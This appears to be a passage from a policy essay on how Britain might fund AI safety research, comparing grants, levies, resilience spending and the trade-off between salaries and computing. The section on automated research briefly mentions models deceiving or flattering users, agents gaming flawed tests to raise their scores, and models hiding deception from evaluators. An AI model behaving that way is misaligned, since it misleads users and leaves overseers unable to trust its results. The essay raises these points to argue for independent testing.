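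The gap between current spending and the target depends on how much of UKRI's AI spending counts as safety research. A third of the combined total of UKRI's AI line and the institute's enlarged budget would be £648 million. The institute would already provide £360 million of that, leaving £288 million, or £72 million a year. Any safety research that UKRI already plans would reduce the gap further. For example, if UKRI split its AI line equally among the six priorities in its strategy, trustworthy AI would receive £264 million and the gap would almost disappear. UKRI's published figures do not show how much of the line will go to safety research, so Britain could be close to the target or far from it.

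### Whether enough good projects exist

The Alignment Project is the best evidence of how much more money researchers could use. It received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to the AI Security Institute, which shortlisted 101 of them for the full application stage. The project funded 60, at an average of about £450,000 each.

Some good projects almost certainly missed out. Funding the other 41 on the shortlist at the average amount would have cost about £18 million. If the Alignment Project had funded 18 per cent of proposals, as NSF did in 2025, it would have supported 144 projects at a cost of £65 million. A round of that size every year would cost £260 million over four years, about half of the £528 million.

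Spending the full £528 million on grants of average size would require about 1,170 projects, more than the 800 applications in the first round. Some applicants would return with new ideas, and a reliable programme would attract people who did not apply in 2025. But many of those 800 applications came from abroad, and UKRI mostly funds research in Britain. UKRI would also have to accept many proposals that the first reviewers rejected, unless it offered much larger grants.

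The supply of researchers is a tighter limit. At £100,000 each for salary and other costs, £132 million a year would pay for 1,320 researchers, more than ten times the institute's technical staff. UKRI could retrain people from neighbouring subjects such as computer security, statistics, psychology and the mathematics of proof instead of trying to outbid AI companies. They would need a year or two to become productive.

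It would make sense to increase the grants to about £65 million a year and judge the quality of the next group of projects before going further. If reviewers still had to turn down excellent proposals, UKRI could raise the budget again. A government that committed to a third at the start would have to spend the money whether or not good projects appeared, and applicants would have a strong incentive to relabel their work as safety research.

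### Objections to paying for it from research budgets

Companies have better access to their own models than any university, and strong reasons to prevent serious harm, which could bring lawsuits, lost customers and strict laws. Critics of public spending conclude that companies will do most of the useful research without public money, and do it better. This is probably true of research that depends on the inner workings of an unreleased model. Governments can narrow this gap in access through negotiation, as Britain's institute has done for many leading models, but universities rarely get the same terms. A funder could therefore give public grants mainly for tests and methods that work on models anyone can download, and leave each company to make its own product reliable.

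Some safety research also makes AI more capable. Researchers concerned about safety helped develop a way to train models on human ratings of their answers. Companies then used it to turn language models into popular chatbots, which drew more investment into AI. Someone who wants AI to advance more slowly could reasonably see that as a drawback. The research also probably didn't need much public money, because companies have their own reason to pay for methods that improve their products. Research on detecting deception, limiting what an agent can do and investigating accidents seems less likely to speed up AI.

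The meaning of "safety" changes with politics. Both the British and American governments have removed the word from their institutes' names. Britain's October announcement listed the institute under "AI security", alongside spending on disease and hacking. If a law required a third of AI spending to go to safety, a ministry could meet much of the target by reclassifying cybersecurity spending as safety. The public would learn more from a list of projects, with a sentence on what each is meant to test or prevent, than from a percentage.

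Even people who want more safety research may not want to take the money from other science. Companies create most of the need for testing, so they could pay for it through a levy, much as drug companies pay fees towards the review of their medicines. A 0.1 per cent charge on private AI investment in 2024 would have raised about $109 million, slightly more than Obernolte proposed for the American centre, and the revenue would grow with the industry. The main danger is that the agency might come to depend on the companies it tests. Legislators could limit this risk by fixing the rate in law and giving companies no say over how the agency spends the money.

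A levy is less suitable for open research grants because companies would probably press for research that helps them meet existing rules. Researchers who want to question those rules need a different funder, and research councils already know how to judge such proposals. The most sensible division may be for companies to pay for routine testing and for research budgets to fund work on problems that regulators have not yet recognised.

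### Whether resilience deserves the money instead

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, 2026) calls society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. Resilience is the ability to prevent, withstand and recover from harm, whichever AI system contributes to it. Alignment research protects a hospital only if AI developers adopt it, whereas securing the hospital's computers makes it safer against hackers who use any model, including one that a foreign company has released without safeguards.

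Resilience also has benefits that do not depend on AI. Better monitoring for new diseases would help in a natural epidemic, and fixing software flaws also protects against ordinary criminals. A government that doubts the more alarming forecasts about AI can therefore still justify the cost.

Britain's October 2026 package put more new money into resilience than into the AI Security Institute. HM Treasury announced £165 million for biosecurity, including £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats, and another £130 million for cyber defence. The total, £295 million, is about two and a half times the institute's extra £120 million. It would be hard to argue that the government neglected resilience in favour of safety research in that Budget, though resilience may still be short of money, since protecting a whole country's computers and hospitals costs far more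 than running a research institute.

Resilience spending and safety research also depend on each other. Tests of what AI models can do help a government decide whether to spend its next £10 million on hospital computers or laboratory security. Resilience offers less protection against an AI system that misleads its users, because they may not notice that anything is wrong. Alignment and control research is harder to replace for that problem. If money is short, large sums should probably go to resilience first, and most of that money need not come from a research budget. Safety research can use smaller sums well.

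### Salaries or computing

AI systems have begun to do some safety research themselves, which could change what a grant needs to pay for. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, 2026) describes AI agents at Anthropic that worked as alignment researchers. The agents reduced ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and flattery of users. The agents' best methods worked better than ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

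The result suggests that a shortage of staff need not limit every kind of safety research. Once researchers have defined a failure and found a way to measure it, agents can try many solutions and keep the ones that score best, and more computing allows more attempts. Small models suit this work because agents can train and test them with little computing, and a university could do the same on a public cluster.

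Agents are much worse at deciding which research is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked AI models to choose the better safety proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for people and 50 per cent for guessing. When Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models in November 2026, two scored near chance and one below it, so general progress in AI has not yet solved this problem.

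An average Alignment Project grant of £450,000 could fund two researchers for two years, at £100,000 a year each, and leave £50,000 for computing. That would buy about 32,000 chip-hours at the £1.55 per chip-hour estimated for Britain's public machines. With one researcher instead of two, the grant could buy about 161,000 chip-hours, five times as many, though some of the money would have to pay for the agents.

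The exchange would be worthwhile for a project with a good measure of success, but a mistake for one still trying to define the problem, because the remaining researcher would have five times as much computing and less time to think about how to use it. Faster automated research also creates more work for the people who design tests and check results for flaws. An agent can raise its score by exploiting a flaw in the test, and a model that has learned to hide deception may look the same as one that has stopped deceiving.

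Companies will probably run most automated safety research, because they have the strongest models and the most chips. This weakens the case for using public money to search for fixes to well-known failures, but strengthens the case for paying people outside the companies to write the tests, keep some of them secret from developers and repeat the experiments on other models. In the near term, extra public money looks better spent on salaries for people who can do this than on a large new computing budget.

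Public funders should also be careful about accepting computing in place of cash. OpenAI and Anthropic have offered Britain's new biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million in credits for their models, which is more than the government is spending on the whole biosecurity initiative. The offer may suit a laboratory that wants to detect diseases, but a safety institute that relied on similar credits could continue its work only with permission from the companies it was testing. It would do better to pay for its own access, and to let its grant holders move money between salaries and computing as they learn which tasks the agents can do.
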